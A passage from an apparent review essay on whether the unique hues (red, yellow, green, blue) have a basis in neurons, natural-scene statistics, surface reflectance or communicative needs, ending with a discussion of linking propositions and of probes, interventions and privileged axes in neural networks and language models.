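*Local variations in L/M ratio influence the detection and color naming* derives the further prediction that, if the hue cells depend on S-cone input, tiny spots of light should look coloured more often when they fall near an S cone. But the same prediction follows from a theory without special cells, in which the brain uses a nearby S cone's lack of response to work out what wavelengths are present. Finding the effect would therefore not show which theory is right.

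S-cone input may not be confined to rare cells either. *Connectome of a human foveal retina* traces the wiring in a sample of human retina and finds that H1 horizontal cells, a major source of the midget cells' surrounds, probably carry signals from all three cone types. This wiring could give the red–green channel its S-cone input without a separate hue pathway. The paper describes the site of that input as still unclear, with recent evidence for both the retina and V1.

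### The colour patches of macaque V4

Neither proposal requires cells that respond best to exactly the four unique hues, but finding such cells would strongly support Hering. Stoughton and Conway (2008) made the best-known claim to have found them, in *Neural basis for unique hues*. The cells were in globs, which are patches a few millimetres across in and around the macaque's area V4 that respond more strongly to colour than the tissue between them. As a population, the cells seemed to respond most strongly to colours near the unique hues.

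John Mollon objected in 2009 that the stimuli could have produced this result. The colours were as saturated as the monitor could make them, and a monitor can make some hues far more saturated than others. For example, a cell that follows the cosine rule might prefer a hue 30 degrees from the monitor's red. If the red has a saturation of 1 and the preferred hue reaches only 0.7, the cell's response is 0.87 to the red and 0.70 to its preferred hue, so it will look tuned to red. Mollon suggested that ordinary cells tuned to the cone-opponent axes, like those in the LGN, might explain the data.

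Bevil Conway then joined a reanalysis that tested this suggestion. Bohon, Hermann and colleagues (2016), in *Representation of Perceptual Color Space in Macaque Posterior Inferior Temporal Cortex*, used recordings from 300 glob cells and 181 cells between the globs in two monkeys. Each cell had responded to 135 colours, 45 at each of three luminance levels.

The researchers simulated populations of 181 cells, varying how narrowly each cell was tuned and which hues the population preferred. In some simulations, the preferences were spread evenly around the circle of CIELUV, a colour space designed so that colours an equal distance apart look equally different. In others, a growing share of cells preferred hues within 5 degrees of the unique hues or of the ends of the cone-opponent axes. To address Mollon's objection, the researchers multiplied each simulated response by the saturation of the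 colour. They then ranked the real and simulated cells by preferred hue, compared them pair by pair, and repeated the procedure 1,000 times.

The glob cells best matched a population with narrow tuning and preferences spread fairly evenly around the hue circle, with some bias towards warm colours. Mollon was therefore right to doubt that they prefer the unique hues, but they didn't resemble LGN cells either. They also kept much of their hue tuning when luminance changed, as cells that represent hue should.

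The correction for saturation is rough because it assumes that a cell's response rises in proportion to saturation. Bohon and colleagues say nobody had established this, and they call for new recordings with evenly spaced colours. A fit to a whole population could also miss a handful of cells devoted to the unique hues. But other work agrees with the main result. Mehrani, Mouraviev and Tsotsos (2020), in *Multiplicative modulations enhance diversity of hue-selective cells*, cite research by Zaidi and colleagues that found no special role for the unique hues in people's judgements or in neurons of the inferior temporal cortex, which lies beyond V4.

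Mehrani and colleagues also built a computer model that shows how narrow tuning could arise. In its layer for area V2, some cells multiply an L- or M-opponent signal by an S-opponent signal instead of adding them. A product is large only when both signals are present, so these cells respond to a smaller range of hues. Their tuning bandwidth averaged 30 degrees, compared with 53 degrees for cells that don't multiply. The cell that multiplies a decrease in L by a decrease in S responds best near unique green.

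Multiplication also avoids the bent-line problem, because each hue can have its own mechanism and none has to be the exact opposite of another. This would fit the finding that a person's unique yellow doesn't predict their unique blue. But the same operation can produce cells for many hues between the axes. The next layer, for V4, has cells for red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta because the researchers set its weights to produce those six. The model shows that the brain could build cells for the unique hues, but it doesn't explain why the brain would build only those four.

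### Unique hues in human brain activity

Monkeys can't say which yellow looks pure to them, so the comparison with unique hues relies on average human judgments. Studies of people avoid this problem, but they measure the combined activity of very large numbers of neurons.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. In *Unique hues*, a 2011 book chapter, Sophie Wuerger describes training a computer program to tell from fMRI patterns which unique hue a person was seeing. Wuerger reports that the program failed with patterns from the LGN but did better than chance with patterns from V1, and takes this as strong evidence that the unique hues originate in the cortex.

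The method can't support that conclusion. Signals for conscious colour vision reach V1 mainly through the LGN, whose cells respond quite differently to the four hues. The LGN must therefore carry the information, and the failure there more likely reflects the difficulty of separating intermingled cells in a small structure. Success in V1 shows that its activity differs between the four hues, but it would probably also differ between orange, lime, teal and purple.

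Comparing unique hues with other hues is more informative. In an fMRI study, Kuriki and colleagues compared unique hues with hues on the cardinal axes and found no significant difference in brain activity (abstract in *The 13th Annual Asia Pacific Conference on Vision, 2017*). Activity did differ between a task about the colours and one about letters, so the method could detect some changes. But cells for unique hues could still be too few or too scattered for it to detect.

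Electrical recordings from the scalp are better at measuring when a response happens. Forder and colleagues (2017), in *A neural signature of the unique hues*, had 23 people choose their own four unique hues and four intermediate ones (orange, lime, teal and purple). The participants then watched for a target hue, which changed from block to block, while the researchers recorded the response to the other hues. The researchers examined several peaks in the signal without predicting which would differ.

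The difference appeared in a peak called the posterior P2, which came at an average of 232.1 milliseconds for unique hues and 234.3 for intermediate ones. The two earlier peaks came at nearly the same time for both groups.

The gap of 2.2 milliseconds is small, and the four unique hues didn't contribute equally to it. The peak came at 233.1 milliseconds for green and 233.7 for blue, compared with 234.8 for teal and 234.4 for purple. The unique hues averaged 232.1, so red and yellow must have averaged about 230.9 and account for most of the difference.

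Naming habits could also explain it. People say "red" and "yellow" far more often than "lime" or "teal", and the participants had to keep a target colour in mind while they watched. More than a fifth of a second after a colour appears, the brain has had time to start recognising it as a familiar category. A study with people who use "teal" every day, or whose language has a common word for it, could help show whether the effect comes from practice with a word or from the special look of a hue.

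Appearance does seem to affect earlier responses in a different way. *Asymmetries in hue percepts and early cortical color coding* reports that early electrical responses to a change of hue vary around the colour circle, broadly as hue scaling predicts. The cortical response tends to be larger where a small change in the stimulus makes a large difference to the hue people report. The early cortex may therefore stretch some parts of the circle and compress others, which it could do without cells reserved for red, yellow, green and blue.

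### Asking people how red a colour is

Ambati, Narhi-Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the neural representations of color appearance*, scanned ten people's brains while they judged how much of each unique hue they saw. On each trial, they saw a rotating spiral in one of eight hues: their own unique red, yellow, green and blue, and the four mixtures between them. In one block of trials they rated only redness, by pressing a button for "none", "some", "mostly" or "all". In other blocks they rated yellowness, greenness or blueness. The same orange spiral could therefore appear in both the redness and blueness blocks.

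The researchers compared how similar a brain region's activity was for different hues. If a region represents hue, its activity for red should resemble its activity for orange more than its activity for green, whatever the task. If it represents the amount of redness, then yellow, green and blue should produce similar activity during the redness task, because none of them contains red. The researchers worked out both patterns in advance and searched the whole brain for regions that matched them.

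In and around hV4, the human counterpart of V4, activity followed the similarity of the hues regardless of the task. Patterns like Hering's appeared in the frontal eye fields and the intraparietal sulcus, parts of the frontal and parietal cortex, where they depended on both the hue and the question. These regions showed no selectivity for colour when people simply looked at the spirals.

Earlier studies disagree about how much the task affects colour areas. Goddard and Mullen (2025), in *Temporal Evolution of Color Representations Measured with Magnetoencephalography*, cite work by Brouwer and Heeger in which hV4 and a neighbouring area grouped colours into categories more strongly when people were categorising them than when their attention was elsewhere. Goddard and Mullen recorded magnetic fields from the brains of eight people viewing 14 hues at three luminance levels. In one task people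 looked for two identical colours in a row, and in the other for two colours from the same category. In both tasks the brain's response first grouped similar hues together and then separated them more finely, with only a subtle sign of a task difference late in the response.

Attention may account for much of this disagreement. Brouwer and Heeger compared attending to colour with attending to something else, whereas both of Goddard and Mullen's tasks and all four of Ambati and colleagues' required attention to colour. Attending to colour could sharpen its representation in hV4 even if the choice of colour task changes that representation very little.

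The frontal and parietal patterns are harder to interpret because people gave their ratings by pressing buttons. During the redness task, yellow, green and blue should all lead to the answer "none". A region that represented only the person's answer, or prepared the finger movement, would respond similarly to those three hues, producing a Hering-like pattern without representing redness as a sensation. Changing which button means "none" from trial to trial would help to separate the movement from the judgement.

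The participants must still have had some stable basis for their answers, since each of them could find a personal unique yellow before the scan. A map of hue like the one in hV4 could provide it. The map wouldn't need a red–green axis, because other regions could rate redness by comparing the current hue with a remembered red.

Repeating the experiment with different questions could test this idea, since Bosten and Boehm's participants had no more trouble with orange or teal than with Hering's hues. If the frontal and parietal patterns were organised around orange when people rated "orangeness" in the scanner, the red–green structure that Ambati and colleagues found would probably be a product of the question. If the patterns were still organised around red, yellow, green and blue whatever people rated, Hering's theory would have some of the neural support it has lacked. It remains possible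 that the brain has no permanent red–green axis and constructs one when someone asks how red a colour is.

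## Other explanations of why four hues stand out

Nobody has found cells reserved for red, yellow, green and blue, yet many people pick out these four hues as unmixed and describe other colours in terms of them. Some researchers have therefore looked for the reason outside the brain, in the colours of natural scenes or the way surfaces reflect light. Others think the four hues stand out because of what people use colour for.

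### What natural scenes contain besides correlations

Principal component analysis of natural images gives the cone-opponent axes, not the unique hues. Belsten and colleagues asked what structure remains in the images after the analysis removes the correlations between cones.

They combined five public collections into a set of 503 images from Japan, Spain, Israel, Portugal, the United States and Australia, and analysed the L, M and S signals of about 226 million pixels. They left out images of manufactured objects because people choose the colours of paint and plastic, and those choices could reflect the preferences the study set out to explain. Photographers also choose what to photograph, so some human preference may remain in the images.

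For four of the collections, the team converted each cone catch v into a response:

response = 1 − exp(−v / average v in the image)

A pixel with the average catch gets a response of 0.63, and one with twice the average gets 0.86. Dividing by the average imitates the way cones adapt to the prevailing light. (The fifth collection came with a similar conversion.)

The principal components were almost exactly those that Ruderman and colleagues had found in 1998. The light–dark component had more than ten times the variance of the next one. The team rescaled all three to a variance of 1, a step called sphering. After sphering, any three perpendicular axes give uncorrelated signals with equal variance, so if some directions are still special, variances and correlations can't explain why.

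The team found such a difference in the tails, the rare values far from the average. A standard measure of how heavy the tails are is excess kurtosis, which for a signal with an average of zero is:

excess kurtosis = average of signal⁴ / (average of signal²)² − 3

A bell curve scores 0. A signal that is zero in 29 pixels out of 30, and equally often +1 or −1 in the rest, scores 27. In the images, the light–dark signal scored −0.6, the S signal 4.3 and the L−M signal 27.0. Most pixels are nearly neutral on L−M, but a few are far more colourful than they would be if the signal followed a bell curve. The L−M score was between 20 and 27 in four of the collections and 4.3 in the fifth, which had only 12 images.

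The tails are also lopsided, with extreme values more common at the L end of L−M than at the M end, and at the low-S end of the other axis than at the high-S end. Compressing the cone signals should have shortened the tails, so it probably didn't create them. Belsten and colleagues suggest that the tails come from patches of saturated colour, such as foliage, sky and fruit, but haven't yet traced them to particular parts of the images.

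### A code that uses few directions at a time

Sparse coding looks for a set of directions such that each colour needs only a few of them. With m directions, the model minimises:

E = ½ × |x − (s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + sₘaₘ)|² + λ × (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₘ), with no s below zero

Here x is the colour of one pixel, as three coordinates after sphering. Each a is a basis vector, a direction of length 1 that stays the same for all colours. Each s is the amount of that direction in this colour. The first term grows with the gap between the colour and the model's reconstruction of it. The second grows with the total of the amounts, and λ sets how much that total matters relative to the gap.

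The amounts describe a route from grey to the colour along the permitted directions, and their sum is the route's length. A colour that lies exactly on a basis vector can be reached in a straight line, the shortest possible route. Training alternates between finding the best amounts for a sample of colours and turning the directions slightly to lower the average E. Since colours far from grey have the longest routes, the directions tend to turn towards the heavy tails.

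The model rules out negative amounts because the tails are lopsided. With negative amounts, each direction would also have to serve for its exact opposite. The restriction means that the model needs at least four directions to reach every part of a three-dimensional space. Belsten and colleagues tried four to eight:

| Number of directions | Where they point |
|---|---|
| 4 | red, yellow-green, bluish white, bluish black |
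| 5 | red, yellow-green, blue, white, black |
| 6 | red, yellow, green, blue, white, black |
| 7 | red, yellow, green, blue, white, brown, dark blue or purple |
| 8 | red, yellow, green, blue, violet, white, black, brown |

With five directions, the yellow-green and blue directions cover the greens between them. When a sixth direction is added, it covers the greens, and the other two move to yellow and to the middle of the blues. The six directions then match Hering's full list, including black and white, even though the calculation uses no colour names.

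### Why red and green are never active together

The six-direction model also reproduces colour opponency. This can be worked through with four invented directions in the cone-opponent plane, chosen to keep the arithmetic simple and to lie fairly close to people's average unique hues:

| Direction | L−M | S−(L+M) | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 | 0° |
| Blue | −0.8 | 0.6 | 143° |
| Green | −0.8 | −0.6 | 217° |
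| Yellow | 0.6 | −0.8 | 307° |

One unit of red plus one unit of green leads to the point (0.2, −0.6) by a route of length 2, but 0.6 of yellow plus 0.2 of green leads there by a route of length 0.8. Whenever a code contains both red and green, swapping some of each for yellow and a little green shortens the route without changing the colour, so the code with the lowest E never contains both.

In this example, red and blue are 143 degrees apart, the same as red and green, yet they combine. Their sum is (0.2, 0.6), a purple, and no other direction lies between them to offer a shorter route to it. Red and green exclude each other because yellow lies between them, so they don't have to be exact opposites. This fits the human data, in which the line from unique red through grey to unique green is bent.

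A simpler code lacks this property. In it, each unit projects the colour onto its own direction and replaces any negative result with zero, a step called rectification. For the colour (0.2, −1.1), the yellow unit gives 1, the green unit 0.5 and the red unit 0.2, so the red and green units are active together.

Sparse inference begins with the same projections but then adjusts each unit for what the others already account for. The adjustment depends on how far two directions overlap, which is 0.6 for red and yellow and −0.8 for red and green. The red unit's value becomes 0.2 − (0.6 × 1) + (0.8 × 0.5) = 0. Only yellow and green remain, and together they reproduce the colour exactly. (The real model also reduces the amounts slightly because of λ.)

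Belsten and colleagues ran the full model on 10,000 random pixels and found the same exclusion between red and green, blue and yellow, and black and white. In their comparison, projection and rectification also left large areas of the plane where only the red or only the blue unit responded, so many different colours gave identical outputs.

However, any four directions spread around the plane would show the same exclusion as Hering's hues. A model with teal, lime, orange and purple, for example, would never combine teal with orange. So sparse inference can explain why four elementary hues would form two exclusive pairs, but only the images can explain why those hues are red, yellow, green and blue.

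### How far the match goes

Belsten and colleagues compared their six directions with two alternative sets that also included black and white. One used the ends of the cone-opponent axes, and the other used teal, lime, orange and purple. Across a range of λ values, the learned directions reproduced the colours more accurately and with smaller amounts. The team then rotated the four hue directions in each set together around the light–dark axis and calculated E at every angle. E was lowest for the learned set with no rotation.

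This test confirms that training found a good solution, but it isn't independent evidence for the unique hues. Training selects directions for their low E, so turning them should raise E. A more demanding test would be to give the model the hues that people choose and measure how close their E is to the lowest value.

The choice of six directions also needs justifying. Adding a direction can never raise the lowest E the model could reach, so E gives no reason to stop at six. The researchers single out six because the match with Hering appears there. However, red, yellow, green and blue stay almost unchanged with seven and eight directions, so the result doesn't depend entirely on choosing six.

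As in human settings, red lies close to an axis, other hues tend to fall between the axes, and the lines between opponent hues are bent. Belsten and colleagues don't claim that the angles match exactly, because sphering scales the axes differently from detection thresholds and because people vary so much. The same general arrangement appeared in each of the five collections separately. But the team left out another large collection because its principal components were substantially different. They don't yet know why, so it isn't clear how widely the result applies.

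The model ignores space and objects. It treats each pixel as a separate sample, so a wide stretch of sky counts for more than a ripe berry, even if the berry matters more to a hungry animal. Earlier models that learned from small image patches developed detectors for coloured edges, but none produced the unique hues. Belsten and colleagues think the spatial patterns may have hidden the structure of the colours. But real neurons receive colour and shape together, so a model of colour alone can't predict how single cells respond. The researchers suggest that large populations of neurons might represent the hues instead, which would explain why nobody has found single cells tuned to them.

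### Surfaces that simplify light

Philipona and O'Regan (2006), in *Color naming, unique hues, and hue cancellation predicted from singularities*, instead studied how a surface changes the light that falls on it. Let u be the L, M and S signals that the incoming light would produce, and v the signals from the reflected light. For natural lights, v = A × u is very accurate, where A is a table of nine numbers that describes the surface.

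Most of these tables have three real eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is the factor by which the surface scales one particular mixture of cone signals without turning it into a different mixture. Some invented values show why they matter:

| Surface | Eigenvalues | Largest ratio between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Grey | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |
| Dull turquoise | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Yellow | 0.7, 0.6, 0.06 | 10 |
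| Red | 0.6, 0.06, 0.05 | 10 |

As the light changes, the signals from the turquoise surface can vary in all three dimensions. Those from the yellow surface stay close to a plane, and those from the red one stay close to a line. Philipona and O'Regan call surfaces like the yellow and red ones singular, and use the largest ratio to measure how singular each surface is. The idea is that the signals from a singular surface are more predictable when the light changes, which could make its colour a useful reference point.

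They compared this measure with the World Color Survey, in which about 2,640 speakers of 110 languages chose the best examples of their colour words from a chart of Munsell chips. The most singular chips lay close to the most popular examples of red, yellow, green and blue. The two chips were the same for yellow and one hue step apart for red and green. For blue, they were two steps apart in hue and two in lightness.

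In *Reply to Philipona and O'Regan*, Johnson and Wright objected that the calculation uses different axes for each surface, and that any colour has coordinates of zero on axes chosen to suit it. Philipona and O'Regan answered in *Reply to Johnson and Wright* that their result concerns the tables, not the coordinates of colours. They are right about this, because the eigenvalues of a table stay the same whatever axes one uses for the cone signals.

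Johnson and Wright also questioned the use of ratios. Philipona and O'Regan agreed that the question was fair, but replied only that their measure was the one that matched the survey. This leaves open how many other reasonable measures would have failed to match it.

The survey offers limited support for four special hues. Johnson and Wright point out that only 38 of the 110 languages had basic words for all four. Only 752 speakers chose the most popular yellow chip and 253 the most popular blue, compared with about 2,000 each for black and white. Philipona and O'Regan replied that they had reported a striking coincidence and had not claimed a theory linking it to naming.

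Witzel, Cinotti and O'Regan (2015), in *What determines the relationship between color naming, unique hues, and sensory singularities*, later tested what the coincidence depends on. They found that it remained when they changed the lights, and even when they replaced human cones with very different sensors, but not when they changed the chips. With the most saturated Munsell chip at each hue and lightness, singularity accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in how often people chose a chip. With chips of roughly uniform saturation, it accounted for 2 per cent, and the most singular chips were no longer close to the unique hues.

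Saturation could therefore produce much of the match, because people tend to choose vivid chips as best examples and vivid chips tend to be singular. The original study found peaks near the unique hues even among colours of equal purity, a physical measure related to how close a light is to a single wavelength. But Witzel and colleagues conclude that the strong relationship depends on a particular property of the most saturated Munsell chips. Because a manufacturer chose the pigments in these chips, they are a poor substitute for natural surfaces such as leaves and fruit, and the theory needs stronger evidence from those surfaces.

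Belsten and colleagues suggest the two accounts may be connected, because the surfaces that keep their colour best under changing light may also produce the heavy tails in natural scenes. They haven't tested this.

### The case against both halves of Hering's theory

The Tsimane' experiment by Conway and colleagues is part of a broader argument against Hering's theory. In 2023 the same three researchers divided the theory into two claims and rejected both. The psychological claim is that Hering's three pairs, including black and white, are necessary and sufficient for describing any colour. The physiological claim is that three innate brain mechanisms encode those pairs.

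Searches for neurons that match the unique hues have had so little success that the physiological claim is doubtful. Conway and colleagues challenge the psychological claim with evidence that infants' colour categories include purple and don't line up with the unique hues. The hue-scaling results with teal, orange, purple and lime also count against the psychological claim.

Careful observers have not always agreed about which hues look unmixed. Arstila, in *What makes unique hues unique?*, describes how Goethe treated green as secondary, like orange and violet. The philosopher Franz Brentano, who also studied colours as they appear, concluded that green looks like a blend of blue and yellow. Helmholtz thought all colour sensations were simple. Arstila found no systematic study of whether everyone experiences exactly these four hues as unmixed. These disagreements weaken the claim that the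 four are obvious to anyone who looks, but they don't affect the evidence for colour opponency.

Conway, Malik-Moraleda and Gibson propose an alternative they call utility-based coding. On this view, the retina's opponent signals encode wavelength efficiently while preserving fine spatial detail, and the brain separately produces colour categories adapted to what people need to do with colour. The retinal axes and the named hues would then serve different purposes, so there's no reason to expect them to coincide. Bohon and colleagues had already asked in 2016 whether people learn the importance of the unique hues from behaviour.

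### Efficient words for colours

Research on colour vocabularies supports the idea that categories adapt to use. If a language had one word for all colours, listeners could not tell from it which colour a speaker meant. Having more words lets listeners identify colours more precisely, but gives speakers more to learn.

The information bottleneck method quantifies this trade-off. It measures a vocabulary's complexity as the information that a word carries about the colour the speaker has in mind. A single word for all colours carries 0 bits. Two equally common words with a sharp border between them carry 1 bit, and four carry 2. For each level of complexity, the method gives the smallest possible loss of information for the listener. *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning* repeated Zaslavsky and colleagues' analysis of the World Color Survey and found that real languages lie close to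 this limit, mostly towards its simpler end.

Artificial neural networks can also develop this kind of efficiency. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, trained networks to play a colour-discrimination game. The networks' colour vocabularies balanced accuracy and complexity much as human languages do, but only when the networks had to communicate in discrete symbols. *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication* reports that simple learning from rewards can also produce nearly optimal ways of dividing up colours.

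Human perception can still influence such models through how they represent colours. *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity* follows Zaslavsky and colleagues in representing colours in CIELAB, a perceptual colour space, so the resulting vocabularies aren't independent of human colour vision.

Communicative need may also influence which colours get their own words. According to *Do we feel colours?*, all known languages have more basic words for warm colours than for cool ones, probably because people have more need to talk about warm colours.

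Efficient naming explains how a language with a given number of colour words is likely to divide up the colours. It doesn't explain why there are four elementary hues, because efficient vocabularies can have fewer words or more. English has basic words for both yellow and orange, and efficiency doesn't explain why only orange looks like a mixture. The evidence that colour categories serve communication therefore does little to explain why some hues look unmixed.

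### Monkeys without words

If vision alone produced colour categories, macaques should have them too, because their colour vision is very similar to ours. Garside, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *The origin of color categories*, showed four macaques a coloured disc and, after a short delay, rewarded them for looking at the exact match among four options. Mistakes should be biased towards the centre of a category, so the experimenters looked for this bias in 209,456 trials.

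The monkeys' errors at first suggested that they shared two colour categories, centred on peach and teal, but uneven spacing between the test colours explained the errors better. If some neighbouring colours are simply harder to tell apart than others, the animals should mistake each neighbour for the other equally often. A category should instead make them mistake colours near its edge for colours nearer its centre more often than the reverse. Only one monkey showed a category of its own.

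People tested in a similar way show four shared categories, which suggests that language or a similar ability helps to create them. But the human categories in these tests are pink, orange, green and blue, so the method doesn't recover Hering's four hues even in people. According to *Swiping colors in virtual reality*, these categories also don't match the World Color Survey. Garside and colleagues explain that a set of equally light and saturated colours has no good red or yellow, which makes the experiment a poor test of those two hues.

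Experience may create colour categories without language. *Color categories in macaque monkeys acquired through long-term engagement* (Feibes, Loggia and colleagues, 2026) describes two monkeys trained over nine years to associate shapes with colours, using twelve objects in six hues. In a separate matching task, their errors suggested four to six categories, compared with an apparent two in untrained animals. However, an analysis meant to separate true categories from uneven spacing was inconclusive.

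The monkey results don't rule out the sparse-coding account. The model describes each colour by continuous amounts of several hues, and Belsten and colleagues say it isn't clear that this would create category biases in a matching task.

### Different aims, different axes

All these accounts start from human cone signals, or from a colour space based on human vision, but they differ in what they ask of a code:

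| Aim | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove correlations, using perpendicular axes | Light–dark, S−(L+M) and L−M |
| Describe each colour with small amounts of six directions | Red, yellow, green, blue, black and white |
| Find surfaces whose signals vary in fewer dimensions as the light changes | Munsell chips close to the best red, yellow, green and blue |
| Convey colours accurately with a simple vocabulary | Categories that depend on how many words there are |

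Another possible aim is to identify objects by their colour. *Pareto-Optimal Clustering with the Primal Deterministic Information Bottleneck* looks for the colour words that would best do this for objects such as apples and bananas, using their average colour, and reports some success in finding colour classes. One visual system could serve several of these aims at different stages.

A calculation that arrives at the unique hues therefore doesn't show that the brain uses it. But the accounts make different predictions, which could help to decide between them. The elementary hues should depend on the colours of the scenes people see if the sparse-coding account is right, on which materials reflect light in a simple way if the surface account is right, and on which colours people need to tell apart and talk about if utility-based coding is right. Comparing people from very different landscapes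 could test the sparse-coding prediction, if their languages and ways of using colour were similar.

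## What must be true for an axis to be a named concept

The statement "L−M is the red–green axis" connects a fact about nerve cells to a fact about how colours look. The two facts are stated in different terms, so connecting them requires a further assumption, which vision scientists call a linking proposition.

### Five ways to link cells to experience

In 1960 Giles Brindley argued that words for sensations and words for nerve signals belong to different realms of discourse, so any argument that uses both needs an explicit assumption linking them. The only general assumption he found rigorous enough was that identical signals to the brain produce identical sensations. This makes colour matches safe to interpret, but it can't connect any particular cell with redness.

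Davida Teller was more permissive in "Linking Propositions" (1984), which Noe and Thompson (2002) reprinted in *Vision and Mind*. She sorted the links that vision scientists actually use into five families:

| Family | Claim | Typical use in colour vision |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Identical neural states produce identical sensations | Two lights look the same, so their signals become the same at some stage |
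| Similarity | Similar states produce similar sensations | Violet and red both look reddish, so their neural codes have something in common |
| Mutual exclusivity | States that can't occur together produce sensations that never occur together | Nobody sees a reddish green, so some stage can't signal both at once |
| Simplicity | Simple states produce simple sensations | Unique yellow looks unmixed, so a red–green channel is at its null |
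| Analogy | If neural data look like perceptual data, the first explain the second | Opponent cells resemble opponent colours, so the cells explain the colours |

In the first four rows, the typical use relies on the converse of the claim, which doesn't follow from it. If identical states always produce identical sensations, then lights that look different must produce different states. But lights that affect the cones differently could still look the same if a later stage loses the difference.

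Evidence for one link isn't evidence for another. Nobody sees a reddish green, which suggests that the codes for red and green exclude each other at some stage. This doesn't identify the stage, and Teller notes that later stages need not keep the opponent code. It also doesn't locate the null, which depends on the simplicity link. Teller considers that link particularly weak because people disagree about what counts as simple. Yellow is simple in Hering's theory because one channel is at zero, but in the sparse-coding model it is simple because only one hue unit is active.

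The original names of the LGN cells relied on analogy. Teller cites the work of De Valois and colleagues as the best example of its explicit use. To judge such an analogy, she asks how many kinds of stimuli it covers, whether the cells are similar enough to each other, and how the pattern survives later processing.

Some common links also contradict each other. People who look for a cell tuned to unique yellow usually assume that a cell signals whatever makes it fire fastest. Teller objects that this reasoning would make a cone most sensitive at 570 nanometres a "570-nm detector", although many other lights can produce the same response in it. In opponent theory, a zero response in one channel is instead an essential part of the code for a unique hue. Claiming a match at an axis's extremes is therefore different from claiming a match at its null.

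### Why decoding can't choose between axes

Suppose that redness, r, is a weighted sum of the responses x, with weights w:

r = wᵀx

The notation wᵀx means multiplying each response by its weight and adding the results. Now let a matrix A, a table of numbers, mix the responses into a new set, y = Ax. If A is invertible, the mixing can be undone, so x = A⁻¹y and:

r = wᵀA⁻¹y

Redness is therefore also a weighted sum of the new responses, with weights wᵀA⁻¹.

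Here are three invented codes for the same colour, where S' stands for S−(L+M):

| Code | First response | Second response | Weights for redness | Redness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | L−M = 3 | S' = 1 | 1, 1 | 4 |
| B | (L−M) + S' = 4 | (L−M) − S' = 2 | 1, 0 | 4 |
| C | 2(L−M) + S' = 7 | S' = 1 | ½, ½ | 4 |

A decoder can recover redness perfectly from any of these codes, even though a single cell signals redness only in code B. Successful decoding therefore can't show that a system uses one axis rather than another.

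Some language models have the same freedom in their final step, which compares a vector for the text so far with a vector for each possible next word. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how transforming one set of vectors with an invertible matrix and the other with a matching matrix leaves every output probability unchanged.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that changing the code affects the weights for reading a quantity differently from a change added to the activity. In code A, the weights for reading redness are (1, 1), and raising S' by one unit adds (0, 1), which is 45 degrees from the weights. In code C, the weights are (½, ½) and the same change adds (1, 1), which points in the same direction as the weights. Redness rises by 1 in both codes. The angle between a probe's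 weights and a steering direction therefore means little unless there is a reason to prefer one set of coordinates.

Even with fixed coordinates, the direction that decodes best may have almost no effect on the system. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) studied a small network that predicts the output of a random process with three hidden states. The best prediction depends on the probability of each state, so they knew how the network's output should change if they altered its estimate of those probabilities.

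They compared an ordinary least-squares probe with one that penalised large weights. The ordinary probe decoded the probabilities with about one-fortieth of the penalised probe's error. But when the researchers used each probe to change the estimate, the ordinary probe's output error was about 110 times larger. They also found a plane by training directly on the effects of interventions. The ordinary probe's plane was as much as 89.8 degrees away from it, compared with 28.9 degrees for the penalised probe's.

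The reason is in the formula for the weight that a probe gives to each principal component:

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + penalty)

Suppose one component has a variance of 2 and a covariance of 1, and another has a variance of 0.00001 and a covariance of 0.001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.5 and 100, so the low-variance component dominates the probe. A penalty of 0.01 changes the weights to about 0.5 and 0.1. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty's strength by testing interventions, and they don't claim that a penalty always finds the directions a network uses.

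### What can single out an axis

Applying a nonlinearity to each unit separately is one way to make particular axes matter. Suppose cells can't signal negative values, and two colours have L−M and S' signals of (3, −1) and (3, −2). In code A, both become (3, 0), so the difference is lost. In code B, they are (2, 4) and (1, 5), which remain distinct. No matrix can convert one code into the other any more, and an experimenter could tell the codes apart by testing which colours become indistinguishable under each.

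*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls axes that matter in this way a privileged basis, and notes that interpretable features often don't line up with them. An axis can therefore be special to a system without matching any human concept.

In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested the two properties separately in 12 language models. They randomly rotated each model's activity, which preserves every distance between patterns but changes the axes. They then matched each unit in a second system to the single axis that correlated best with it, and measured the correlation on new sentences.

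The average correlation between models was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after rotation. The gap was small, but it appeared in all 12 comparisons, so some axes recur across models. The original axes also matched linguistic features slightly better, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or a word is pleasant. But the best rotation found matched these features much better still, so most of the information about them doesn't lie along single units.

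The layers De Varda and colleagues studied have no nonlinearity acting on each unit separately. The advantage was close to zero before training and grew during it. They suggest that one cause may be the training algorithm, which scales the update to each weight separately.

Non-Gaussian data can also single out axes, as the heavy tails in natural scenes did for the sparse-coding model. A bell-curve cloud with equal spread in every direction looks the same after any rotation, but with heavy tails the choice of axes matters. The absolute values of the coordinates of a point at (1, 0) add up to 1, but after the axes turn by 45 degrees they add up to about 1.41. A penalty on this sum therefore favours axes that run along the tails. Yao and colleagues explain that the penalty determines the axes except for their order and signs. These axes describe the data, and a brain that receives the data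 may or may not use them.

Selective adaptation gives evidence about which code the system uses. If adaptation halves the first response, the unaffected colours are those with no L−M signal in code A, and those for which L−M and S' cancel in code B. Krauskopf, Williams and Heeley used this principle to identify the cardinal directions, but it doesn't determine what the axes should be called.

An intervention changes the activity directly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes networks that count the objects in a picture. In the middle layers, changing the activity that corresponds to objects affected the answer, although a probe could read the count from that activity only weakly. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from the activity that corresponds to objects, but changing it had no effect on the answer.

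An intervention may show only that a plane of activity matters. Any two non-parallel axes in that plane can describe it, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that naming the individual directions within it requires further evidence.

### An axis that is right 78 per cent of the time

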